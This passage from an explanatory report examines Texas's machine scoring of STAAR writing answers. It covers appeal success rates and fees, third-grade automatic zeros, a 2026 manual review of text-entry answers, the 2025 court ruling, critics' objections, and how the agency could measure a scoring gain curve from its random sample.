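Districts chose which tests to submit, so these percentages are not error rates. The fee gives districts a reason to pick scores that look too low. If a higher score is worth $450 to a district, an appeal pays off on average only when the chance of success is above 10%. An agency official told Alpine's superintendent that districts usually appeal tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of changing.

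The agency emphasises that the 6,200 or so tests whose scores rose are a tiny part of the more than 3 million reading tests taken that year. That share, about 0.2%, isn't an error rate either, because it treats every unappealed score as correct. Neither figure includes scores that were too high.

Some scores would rise on appeal even if the engine were as good as a human scorer. In the random sample, two people agreed on about two thirds of their scores for essay ideas and conventions. If their other scores differ by one point, equally often in either direction, and the differences on ideas and conventions are independent, replacing one person's scores with another's would raise the total for about a quarter of the essays. A statewide figure of 28% is therefore weak evidence that the engine scores worse than people do.

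The results for third grade are harder to explain this way. In Dallas, 85% of about 450 third-grade appeals succeeded, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by at least four points on the ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded.

One possible cause is the automatic zeros. In spring 2024, about 16% of third-grade essays got one, the highest share of any grade, and a wrongly assigned zero could easily rise by four points when corrected. In that year's random sample, which excludes the automatic zeros, third-grade essays averaged 3.38 points from the engine and 3.47 from human scorers, so the engine was only slightly stricter on the essays it graded. However, these figures come from the year before the appeals. The agency has not published a comparison that would settle the question, but a random audit of the zeros would settle it.

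Appeals correct some scores. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 appealed scores rose, and seven of those students went from failing to passing. Because they passed, one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team, and another had time for an advanced course.

Appeals are also an expensive and uneven way to find errors. At $50 for each unchanged score, the 2025 appeals would have cost Dallas about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. Dallas submitted a quarter of the state's appeals. The school's principal, Ben Jones, thought that few parents there would risk $50, because most of the students come from low-income families. With automatic rescoring, students who score one point below a boundary get a second reading without anyone risking $50.

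### The extra credit for 27,200 students

In September 2026, about 27,200 students gained points after a manual review, but the engine had scored none of the answers involved. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes the review as part of an annual check on the results. Scores rose on about 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed. The increases went to some students in sixth to eighth grade and some who took the English I exam.

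The answers were "text entry" responses, in which a student types a number, word or short phrase. The agency checks these against set rules, and its content experts looked for answers that did not fit the original rules but deserved credit. For example, a spokesperson said they might accept "ferst" when the right answer was "first".

One such decision can correct thousands of scores, because it applies to every student who typed the same answer. Neither uncertainty sampling nor the random draw from the engine's scores would have found these errors, because the answers never went through the engine. No student could lose points in this review either, so the 1.7% is not an estimate of all scoring errors. The changes raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts.

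### The dispute over machine scoring

The agency defends the engine partly on cost. The redesigned tests include far more writing, and the agency estimated that using only human scorers would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. It also argues that appeals have changed both human and engine scores because writing is hard to score consistently.

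A group of districts challenged machine scoring in court in 2024 and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister found that the state's experts had supported the engine's validity in detail. He wrote that rescoring an appealed answer can show whether the engine and a human agree, but not necessarily which of them is right. Brister also quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor and adviser to Texas on its tests, who attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from the regional education service centre ESC Region 13, defends the many zeros on the grounds that students wrote off-topic answers or did not answer the question.

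Critics object that the state treats uncertain scores as exact. Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, accepted that scoring varies but said the school ratings don't account for it. Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, did not want to end machine scoring but said two years of successful appeals had damaged trust in it. Cave (2025), writing on behalf of a Texas educators' association in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, argues that districts must either accept doubtful scores or risk money on appeals. The teachers' union Texas AFT, in *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, says machine scoring could encourage schools to teach to the test and neglect creativity.

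The random sample supports the agency on the engine's average performance. In that sample, the engine's agreement with people was also similar across groups such as Black students, Latino students and students still learning English. But Cambium, which built the engine, also carried out the evaluation. One bill listed by LegiPlex (2025) would have allowed machine scoring only with certification by an independent body. An outside evaluation of the random sample and the automatic zeros would provide much better evidence than more appeals.

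### Why Texas has no gain curve

Texas has never varied its review budget as an experiment, so its results do not show how accuracy would change if people scored 10% or 40% of the answers. The estimate that 19% of the short answers contained about 40% of the disagreements covers only one review share. The three rules also can't be compared with one another, because they select different answers for different purposes, and the rule based on performance levels started more than a year after the spring 2024 tests.

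The agency could calculate a curve from data it already has. For more than 900,000 randomly chosen answers, it has an engine score, a confidence value and a score from a human who had not seen the engine's. It could rank these answers by confidence, replace the engine's scores with human ones for any share of them, and count the remaining disagreements. With each student's total score, it could also count how many performance levels would change, and use that to compare uncertainty sampling with reward-based selection. The main limitation is that answers were drawn separately, so most students in the sample have a human score for only one of their three answers. The agency could therefore measure the effect of correcting one answer, but rarely the effect of correcting several by the same student.
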